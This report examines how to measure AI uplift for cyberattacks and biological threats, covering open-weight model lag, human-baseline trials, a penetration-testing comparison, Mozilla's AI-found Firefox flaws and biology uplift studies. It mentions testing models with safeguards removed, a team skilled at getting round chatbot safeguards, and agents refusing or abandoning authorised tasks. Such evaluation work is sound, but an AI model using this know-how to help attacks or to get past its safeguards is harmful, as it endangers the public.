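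Developers can't recall open-weight models, so it matters how soon these models catch up with closed ones. If open-weight models match the best closed model after six months, an attack that only the closed model can carry out today will be widely available in six months, whatever the closed model's developer does.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 had four months earlier. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

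The models had equal token budgets, but their runs cost different amounts. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times. Repeated runs would help if the model failed partly by chance, but not if every run stopped at the same obstacle. AISI also says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

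The estimate doesn't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview, because AISI compared them with closed models released up to February 2026, before the jump in April. Kimi K3, an open model released in July, gave a first indication. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it significantly less capable than the latest closed models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in the results AISI first published in April.

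Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to difficulty sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks than to a lack of security knowledge. A better scaffold might help with some of these difficulties. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index to place a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so that figure isn't evidence that the gap has widened since July.

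Exploit development, where the evidence for Mythos Preview's lead was strongest, has also started to spread to other models. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the corrected versions reached users, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

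## Comparing AI with skilled people who have tools

Comparing one model with another can't show what people would have achieved without either. To measure that, researchers need a tool-assisted human control, a group of people who may use every relevant tool except the AI system under test. Researchers have rarely compared such a group with the newest models, so much of the debate relies on experts' opinions of finished work, how old the discovered flaws are, and records of how often two searchers find the same flaw.

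### What a fair human baseline needs

Developers sometimes report that a model beats people without saying which people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites work by K. Wei and others on claims that models score "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. STREAM, a reporting standard written with advice from 23 experts, calls for developers to describe who took part, how they recruited participants and got them to perform well, and how the human test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard covers chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would extend easily to computer security.

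STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it and still publish a poor comparison. In vulnerability discovery, if a company says a flaw was beyond experts, the control group needs people who find such flaws for a living in that kind of software, because a specialist in websites may be close to a beginner at operating systems. They need the fuzzers, analysers and debuggers they would normally use, and a budget that weighs their wages against the cost of the model's tokens. A flat fee gives people little reason to continue after an unproductive day, whereas a model can carry on until its budget runs out, so a bonus for each confirmed flaw would be fairer.

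The judges should not know who submitted each finding. Hiding names may not be enough, since AI-written reports often have a recognisable style. Someone may also have to rewrite every report in the same format. Researchers can hide this information even when participants know which group they are in. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes an investigator-blinded trial with novices that did this.

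*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) offers a useful design for small groups. Each participant worked on four flawed programs, repairing two by hand and two with an AI assistant. Some participants worked on each program by hand, while others used the assistant for it. They had 30 minutes per program and could search the web throughout. Comparing each person's results with and without the AI removes much of the effect of differences in skill, which could otherwise hide the effect of the AI in a group of ten or twenty.

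### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

The most realistic head-to-head test took place on a working network of about 8,000 computers at a large research university. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten security professionals to look for flaws in the network and gave the same job to six existing AI agents and to ARTEMIS, a scaffold they built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to subagents, and a separate module checks each finding before submitting it.

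Each professional was paid $2,000 and given a student-level account and a machine running Kali Linux, which AISI's models had also used. Lin and colleagues asked them to work for at least ten hours. The agents had identical machines, and only the first ten of ARTEMIS's 16 hours counted. The score for each valid finding depended on its severity and how hard it was to detect and exploit. The table shows some of the 15 ranked entries.

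| Entry | Rank | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2 | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

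ARTEMIS with a mix of models beat nine of the ten professionals. The professional who beat it had explored the network from outside before receiving a machine, so ARTEMIS may have done slightly better than its rank suggests. The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five professionals inside ARTEMIS but only two inside Codex, which stopped work in under 20 minutes. Two other agents refused the task.

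The study's summary compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60 an hour, a figure based on average American salaries. But the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. Ten hours of the $59 version cost about $590, still less than the $2,000 each person in the study received. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times in case they did damage.

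Together, the ten professionals found 49 different flaws. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. One professional's results therefore understate what skilled people can find, and a team could have found many more flaws than any of its members. Repeated runs of ARTEMIS might also have found different flaws, but Lin and colleagues tested each version only once on the full task.

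Skilled people may be able to find a flaw even when only AI agents found it in a test. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that all the professionals missed. The server's outdated encryption made modern browsers refuse to open its control page, and the agents succeeded because they worked from a command line. The professionals' machines had the same command-line tools, and 60% of the professionals had found the same flaw in a newer server, but they gave up on the old one when their browsers failed.

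ARTEMIS, by contrast, struggled with graphical pages and missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found by using one. When Lin and colleagues later gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it seems to have had more trouble noticing these flaws than exploiting them. It also raised more false alarms than most of the professionals. In one case, it mistook a return to the login page for a successful login.

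The conditions differed somewhat from those of a real attack or a normal security test. Professionals usually get one or two weeks, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Ten people are also too few for a reliable statistical comparison. The researchers who built ARTEMIS also devised the scoring and received the findings, which makes hiding the source of each finding especially important. The result is good evidence that an AI agent built on 2025's models could compete with working professionals over one long day, but it gives little indication of what they could find in a month.

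### Larger trials with and without AI

RAND ran a much larger trial for AISI, this time with less skilled people (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). It assigned 157 participants to work with or without AI on three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, which may have reduced the uplift.

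These participants used chatbots from 2025. In June 2026, less than a month after the trial came out, RAND reported that Claude Code had solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its operators gave it simple instructions without useful security knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck. The original participants had up to eight hours. The retest had no new control arm, but it used the same tasks, so the difference between the agent and those participants is strong evidence of wider access. This result can't show that the attacks were beyond experts, because the trial didn't recruit any.

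*Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study by researchers at Arizona State University, the University of Padua and the French institute EURECOM, tested how well 24 experts and 24 novices could understand compiled programs without seeing the source code. Each person did one challenge with an AI assistant and one without. The assistant nearly doubled the rate at which novices understood the programs, bringing them up to the experts' speed, but it made no statistically significant difference to the experts overall. In about 20% of the sessions, people followed false leads from the AI, sometimes spending twice as long on them. The result for experts may no longer hold, because the assistants were of GPT-4o's generation.

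NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest, had 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that supervised AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

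That last result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the human-only group had eight times as many teams. If AI had made no difference and the two groups had been equally able, the best team would still have been human-only about 89% of the time. The article also doesn't report that the organisers assigned teams to the groups at random, so teams that set up an AI agent may have been keener or more skilled to begin with. It is also hard to stop human-only teams from using chatbots in a remote contest.

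None of these experiments tested experienced security researchers and a 2026 model on the same real software, with the same budget and a full set of conventional tools. Most evidence about experts and the newest models comes from companies that used the models on their own products. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. Early users also said the models worked best alongside experienced researchers. These results show what experts can do with AI, but the companies ran no parallel search by the same experts without it.

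### Mozilla's 271 flaws

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the most detailed published account of this kind, reports that Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had earlier led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla gives a high rating to any memory error of certain kinds that normal browsing could trigger, even if it has no working attack. An attacker would usually need to combine several such flaws to take over a computer.

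Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the 423 security bugs fixed in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla's staff found the other 111. Roughly a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in different releases from the 271, a third came from other AI models, and a third came from methods such as fuzzing. AI therefore accounted for about 345 of the 423, even if none of the outsiders used it. In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs.

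The breakdown shows how productive the AI work was, but it doesn't show that conventional methods would have failed with the same effort. Mozilla does not say how many hours or how much computing each method received. It had built a new system around the models, on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, and more than 100 people contributed code to the hardening effort. Counting entries in the public record of security flaws would also be misleading, because Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers.

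Mozilla explains why fuzzing had missed some of the flaws. Many were ways out of the browser's sandbox. Finding them means assuming that an attacker already controls the sandboxed part, then working out which of its messages the trusted part should not accept. Ordinary fuzzers are poor at this, although Mozilla has had some success with special techniques. Other flaws, one of them 15 years old, depended on an unlikely sequence of events in distant parts of the browser. A very small test page could trigger another, but the page had to create a table with more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzers had missed the flaw for years.

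People can read the code and reason about whether a skilled researcher could have found the flaws an AI found. Mozilla wrote that it had found no kind of flaw that humans could find but Mythos Preview could not, and that it hadn't seen any flaw that an "elite human researcher" could not have found. Its explanation is that engineers build Firefox in modules so that people can understand it, so its mistakes should be understandable too. Mozilla's logs also show the model repeatedly failing to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before Mozilla closed it.

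This judgement deserves weight because Mozilla has spent years examining reports from the best researchers, and because it goes against the most dramatic claims about a model that Mozilla was glad to use. But the team made it after reading the finished reports. An engineer who has read a report knows which file matters and which assumption is wrong, so the reasoning can look much easier than it would have been for someone starting with millions of lines of code.

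"Could have found" also has no time limit. If an elite researcher needed two weeks to find and confirm one such flaw, finding all 271 would take one person more than ten years. Mozilla could then be right about each flaw, yet no team it could afford would have found them all before April. Its statement supports the view that humans could have found the flaws one at a time, but includes no estimate of the time or money needed.

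A control arm would allow a comparison with skilled people. Mozilla could have given the unpatched browser to skilled researchers who hadn't seen the fixes, let them use its fuzzers and analysers, and recorded how many of the model's 271 flaws they found in a set number of hours. They would also have found flaws the model missed. Now that the fixes are public, a new trial would have to use code that neither side has searched.

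Readers of the technology site LWN argued about this gap in the comments on its *Firefox* (2026). One pointed out that Mozilla had no proper baseline. Another replied that it did, since Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes and Mythos Preview to 271. The first reader was right that this is a poor experiment, because the models worked on different versions of Firefox and Mozilla says it greatly improved its own methods in the months between. But the second made a fair point that developers who need to fix their browser don't have to run a study first.

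The search had not exhausted Firefox's flaws either. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had found 81 more. Some may be in code written since April, and the figure doesn't show whether people would have found them.

### What a flaw's age shows

A flaw's age is a poor guide to how many hours skilled people spent searching the code for that kind of mistake, which is the relevant measure. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and the one on Mozilla's list that had been in Firefox for 20 years are striking examples, but their age alone does not show that generations of experts examined the code and missed them.

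Suppose an expert has a 1 in 200 chance of spotting a certain flaw in each hour of careful reading. The flaw has about a 90% chance of surviving 20 such hours, but less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000. Even an obvious flaw will survive for 27 years if nobody reads the file. Nobody has published an estimate of the skilled hours spent on the faulty OpenBSD code, so the flaw's age doesn't show whether it was very hard to find or few people had looked.

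Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, shows that a bug's age can be a very misleading measure of how hard it is to find. It went unreported for more than two years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) recounts that a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon then found it independently within days of each other in 2014.

People also keep some flaws secret. In 2017, RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private collection of zero-days and their exploits. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, these had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before becoming public. During that time, anyone relying on public records would have thought the flaws were undiscovered, although someone had already found them and written working exploits.

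The choice of examples exaggerates the effect further. A model that finds thousands of flaws will find some very old ones, and a company will put the oldest in its announcement. The typical age of all the flaws would be more informative, preferably alongside the typical age of those that people and fuzzers found in the same software.

### How often people find the same flaw

Rediscovery rates offer a more direct test. If people without AI often find the same flaws as a model, those flaws were within their reach. Two 2017 studies, done before language models could find such flaws, measured quite different rediscovery rates.

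| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | Zero-days in one private collection | 2,679 flaws, nearly all high or critical, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
| What counted as rediscovery | The flaw became public | A second party reported the flaw before the fix was public |
| Rate | 5.7% within a year, under 1% within 90 days | 12.7% overall |

The studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study compared a secret collection of vulnerabilities with public knowledge, so it would not count a second finder who also kept quiet. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) says that comparing several private collections would be ideal, and that the results apply only to similar collections. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people were searching for flaws at once, and whose developers often pay for reports,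 which gave finders a reason to come forward. Two of them, Herr and Schneier, explain in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (2017) that their study bears on the risk that anyone else will find a flaw, whereas the RAND study concerns how long an intelligence agency could keep a stockpile secret.

The length of the period also matters. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the same flaw again, so Herr and colleagues' method misses later rediscoveries. It can also miss early ones, such as Heartbleed, which is not among the study's duplicates because OpenSSL credited only one of its two finders.

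Duplicate rates range from 3.5% in OpenSSL, based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws, to 21.9% in Android. Herr and colleagues first put the overall rate at 15% to 20%, but lowered it after finding that Google's automatic testing system had generated some of the duplicates in Chrome's records and that individual researchers had reported some flaws twice. Anyone counting duplicate AI reports will face the same problem, since one agent can easily submit the same flaw many times.

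A low rediscovery rate may mean that many flaws remain, and not necessarily that they are hard to find. If two equally skilled teams each find 50 flaws at random in a program with 100 equally findable flaws, they will share about 25, or half of what each team finds. If the program has 1,000 such flaws, they will share two or three, or about 5%, even though each flaw took the same effort to find.

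In Herr and colleagues' data, which predate modern language models, about 87% of serious flaws had only one recorded finder. This weakens the argument that people could not have found a flaw because only an AI reported it.

### Rediscovery when many teams use AI

The best overlap figures from 2026 compare an AI system with a fuzzer. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) examines six months of reports on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Google routinely searches V8's new code with Big Sleep, its AI agent, and Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines. Big Sleep filed 95 vulnerability reports and Fuzzilli 178, but many were duplicates or required no fix. Excluding those, Groß counted 45 vulnerabilities from Big Sleep and 37 from Fuzzilli, with a 25% overlap.

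That method tends to underestimate the overlap. If engineers fix a flaw the day one tool reports it, for example, the other tool may have no chance to find it. Groß therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, which put the overlap at roughly 60%. By either estimate, a good specialised fuzzer could find many of the same flaws as the AI, though each also found flaws the other would have missed. The study didn't compare costs or include a human control group.

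No one appears to have published how often separate teams using AI report the same flaw. By November, Anthropic had marked about 4% of all its findings as duplicates in its public ledger. This is only a rough lower limit, because maintainers had not yet seen most of the findings and so could not have identified duplicates among them. The ledger also doesn't show whether the other finders used AI.

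When someone else finds the same flaw, it matters whether they used AI, because rediscovery with AI is not evidence about what people can do without it. Models learn from much of the same public code and bug reports, and users often give them similar instructions, so two models may notice the same flaw for the same reasons. For instance, when AISLE and Anthropic both reported one flaw in OpenSSL, the overlap showed that it could be found without Anthropic's models, but not that a skilled auditor with a fuzzer would have found it. The same applies when two laboratories' models separately find weaknesses in cryptography.

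Rediscovery can still show what people can do if the second finder can prove that they worked without AI, or if they found the flaw before such tools existed. Such cases are becoming rare. AI was involved in all of curl's recent reports, for example. Public bug reports used to be an imperfect record of what people could find with conventional tools. For new flaws, researchers will increasingly have to pay people to search without AI.

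## Biology trials with internet, expert and software baselines

Biology evaluators already pay people to work without AI. In a typical trial, the organisers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, and everyone can use the internet. Cyber evaluators do this less often, partly because they can usually test a model without volunteers, by letting it attack a simulated network while software records how far it gets. In biology, people have to do much of the important work by hand at a laboratory bench, and nobody can test a weapon to see whether it works. Evaluators therefore measure how much better people do with a model on a safer substitute task, which requires a control group working without one.

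Anthropic argues for trials in which real people attempt realistic work, because a high score on a biology quiz doesn't show that a model helps anyone in practice. It also says evaluators should compare the model with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it takes to be the internet. In its early trials, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the other could also use a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. Each group had only 8 to 10 members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

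### What an internet-only arm measures

An internet-only arm shows how much a model adds to search engines, published papers and online videos. This is close to the comparison in California's law. It doesn't cover everything people could achieve without AI, because someone planning an attack could also ask a former colleague, take a course or buy specialist software.

Organisers have good reason to rule out human help, since advice from a participant's virologist relative could easily outweigh anything the model did. But a chatbot appeals to beginners mainly because it answers questions much as an expert would, and people in the control arm have nobody to ask. Such a trial can show that a model is more useful than a search engine without showing that it is more useful than a knowledgeable friend.

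### Two early trials of planning

The first well-known trial came from RAND. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 teams of three researchers planned imaginary attacks over seven weeks, with each person working up to 80 hours. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two also had a chatbot from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. None of the plans was good enough to use. The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the internet-only teams 3.52, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64).

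The trial was too small to show much more. From the published scores, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues thought that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had AI. An extra team of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards scored highest, but its plan skipped a review stage that had lowered the other scores. The biological part of that plan seems to have come from the members' careful reading of published papers, not from the chatbot.

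OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, all working alone. Half of each group had only the internet. The other half also had GPT-4, and the biologists in that half used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

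Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. Such a correction requires stronger evidence from each comparison, because a researcher who makes many of them will probably find some differences by chance. Walsh (2024) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that critics questioned whether the correction was appropriate. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy. It also noted that the usual statistical methods are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas in a warning system a missed danger may do far more harm.

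OpenAI distinguished between wider access to known threats and help with new ones, and designed the trial to test only access. The graders also scored answers for innovation, and these scores were low with and without GPT-4. But participants had little reason to invent anything when a well-known technique would earn full marks for accuracy.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Participants in both of these trials gave written answers. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, instead tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes this trial, the largest of its kind published so far.

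The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. They attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions held between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions or training on the equipment. They had only a list of goals and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus for completing the study.

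The five tasks together represented a demanding virology project. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. The organisers registered this measure before the work began, so they couldn't choose a more favourable one afterwards.

Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI, and a statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. Participants could use only the laptops and phones that the study provided. In the internet arm, firewalls on the devices and the network blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Participants could read online forums but not post on them. The organisers blocked email and messaging and banned studying at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

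Participants in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Couriers mixed samples from both arms before handing them over, so the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

In the table, the risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

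| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

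Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest gain was in cell culture (keeping living cells growing outside the body), where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total, and a larger share of the AI group reached every step but one. The evidence suggests that AI helped beginners start sooner and get further, but not that it helped more of them finish.

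Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimate of 1.42 comes from a model the researchers fitted after seeing how few people finished. The result for regular attenders leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and it is one of several comparisons, so its P value of 0.025 is only modest evidence. One of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI developers and had a seat on the advisory board. It had no authority over the design, and because of the early registration and blind judging, a sponsor could have had little influence on the results.

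The internet arm provides direct evidence of what beginners can do with online resources alone. Five of them completed all three core tasks, and more than half succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. However, the study supplied the laboratory and materials, and it set the core tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

### What a null result leaves open

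The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant, which means only that chance could plausibly explain it, not that AI doesn't help beginners in the laboratory. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the 6.6% success rate in the internet arm, those limits correspond to success rates of about 1.6% and 17% in the AI arm. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a model that seriously misleads people to one that more than doubles their chances of success.

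The trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect because so few people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, about 12% of the AI arm would have done so, and a trial of this size would have had a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The researchers would have needed roughly 300 people in each arm, about four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

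The trial was planned around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of figures greatly overestimated how many beginners would finish. But each implied a risk ratio of a little over 2, which lies within the trial's interval, so the results don't contradict the predictions of how much AI would help proportionally.

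The trial is evidence against very large effects. If mid-2025 models had made beginners five times as likely to finish, more than 4 of the 77 in the AI arm would almost certainly have finished. This matters because people had made dramatic claims about chatbots and biology, often from quiz scores alone.

A more useful approach is to decide beforehand how much uplift would be worrying, then check whether the interval excludes it. The interval for a typical task, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no effect and a 50% increase in success, so a government that would act on a 50% increase couldn't use the estimate to decide. The interval excludes a fivefold increase, so the estimate is reassuring if the government would act only on an increase that large. OpenAI found that nobody yet knew what level of uplift would be dangerous, and called for research on where to set the limit.

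Larger trials would help, but more people would learn something about creating biological threats, which is partly why OpenAI limited its number of participants.

### Why written tasks show larger gains

The effect of AI was much easier to see in a trial that used questions and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested two groups of biology novices on eight benchmarks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and problem-solving tasks. Most of this second group did only one task, either with or without AI.

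With AI, novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in the success rate. The gain is still large, and the interval excludes a small one. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks.

Novices with AI also beat experts who worked without it on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, compared with 22% for the experts. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time. Novices with AI can therefore match experts' quick answers, but the comparison doesn't show whether they could match experts who had an afternoon to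 work on a question.

The control condition may also have been weak. Most people who answered the written questions were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for doing well. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to believe nobody cheated, but it also gave people little reason to keep searching for answers that were hard to find. Someone with a chatbot needs much less persistence, so a bonus for correct answers might have narrowed the gap.

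In the one benchmark where AI didn't help, both groups had received the published paper that contained the key information for the task. Novices scored 0.58 out of 1 without AI and 0.53 with it. This suggests that much of AI's advantage on other tasks comes from finding the right information. The evidence is only suggestive because an omitted instruction and some model refusals also affected this benchmark.

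The laboratory and computer trials used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the use of better models in one trial can't explain why the results differed. Two differences between the tasks are probably more important reasons.

A model can answer a written test by itself, and novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone. On a molecular biology benchmark, the models scored 49% alone, while novices with access to them scored 25%. In a laboratory, the participant also has to carry out the answer and notice when something goes wrong. In Active Site's trial, both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because beginners learn manual skills more easily by watching. People in the AI arm also struggled when the models gave them wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, since beginners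 often can't spot such mistakes.

The second difference is time. In an invented example, 80% of people with AI have a workable plan after one day, compared with 20% of people with only the internet. After eight weeks, the figures are 95% and 85%. If one in twelve people with a workable plan also has the skill to carry it out, about 8% of the first group and 7% of the second will finish. A test of plans on the first day would show a gain of 60 percentage points, but a trial that counted who had finished at the end would need thousands of people to detect any gain. Active Site's results partly fit this account. The AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates.

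Someone in a hurry would still benefit from the time saved. Neither trial shows how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills and lack only the information, although it may help them most. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists gained more than the students did, but only the biologists had the model that didn't refuse.

### Wider access and results beyond experts

Even a large, well-run trial of this kind can show only that AI gives more people access to an existing capability. The organisers must know the right answer to mark participants' work, so someone has always done the task already. If AI enabled every beginner in Active Site's trial to finish, the result would be alarming, but trained biologists could have done the same work years earlier. Such a trial is relevant to company thresholds for known weapons but provides little evidence about thresholds for novel ones.

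Active Site's trial also covers only some of the steps needed to make a weapon. Participants were given a laboratory, so they never had to set one up or obtain materials without attracting attention. The results also become outdated quickly. Participants used models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill in using them have improved since.

To test whether AI takes people beyond what experts can do, researchers would need to give one group of experts their usual software and another group the same software plus a general AI model, then set both groups a problem that nobody has solved. No one appears to have published such a trial in biology. The nearest attempts are in Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models, and each includes some parts of this design.

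### Experts with AI

To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, none of them weapons specialists, 16 hours each to write a protocol for a difficult virology task that other scientists had already published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and the 10 who used the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people in the control group, who had only the internet.

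Such comparisons are unreliable because the groups are small. In an earlier round, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those who used its successor. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the difference may reflect the schedule or chance. The trial is fair evidence that Mythos Preview helps qualified biologists find and organise published knowledge. It can't show novelty, because the correct protocol already existed.

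In June, Anthropic ran a trial with Mythos 5 that compared plant disease specialists with general microbiologists. Six biologists with PhDs, three from each group, each worked with someone skilled at using AI, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the specialists were among the world's leading experts in plant diseases. Independent graders judged the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

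Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places about one time in five, so the result fits that interpretation. But six teams are too few to distinguish no advantage from a small one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September with two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders still couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart.

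Every team had AI, so the exercise had no control arm. For the June round, graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. Like Mozilla's judgement about the Firefox flaws, these estimates came from people who had already read the finished work. In September, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. A third group, made up of specialists without AI, could have tested both the graders' estimates and the participants' view in two days.

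### Specialist software as a baseline

Biologists' equivalents of fuzzers and static analysers include protein language models, which learn patterns from large collections of protein sequences and can help predict which changes to a protein will work. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 against one called ESM-2. Each had to predict which of 1,000 altered proteins would assemble correctly. The test used unpublished laboratory data that Mythos 5.1 could not have seen in training. Mythos 5.1 did better than ESM-2 even when it had no specialist software and relied on its general knowledge of biology.

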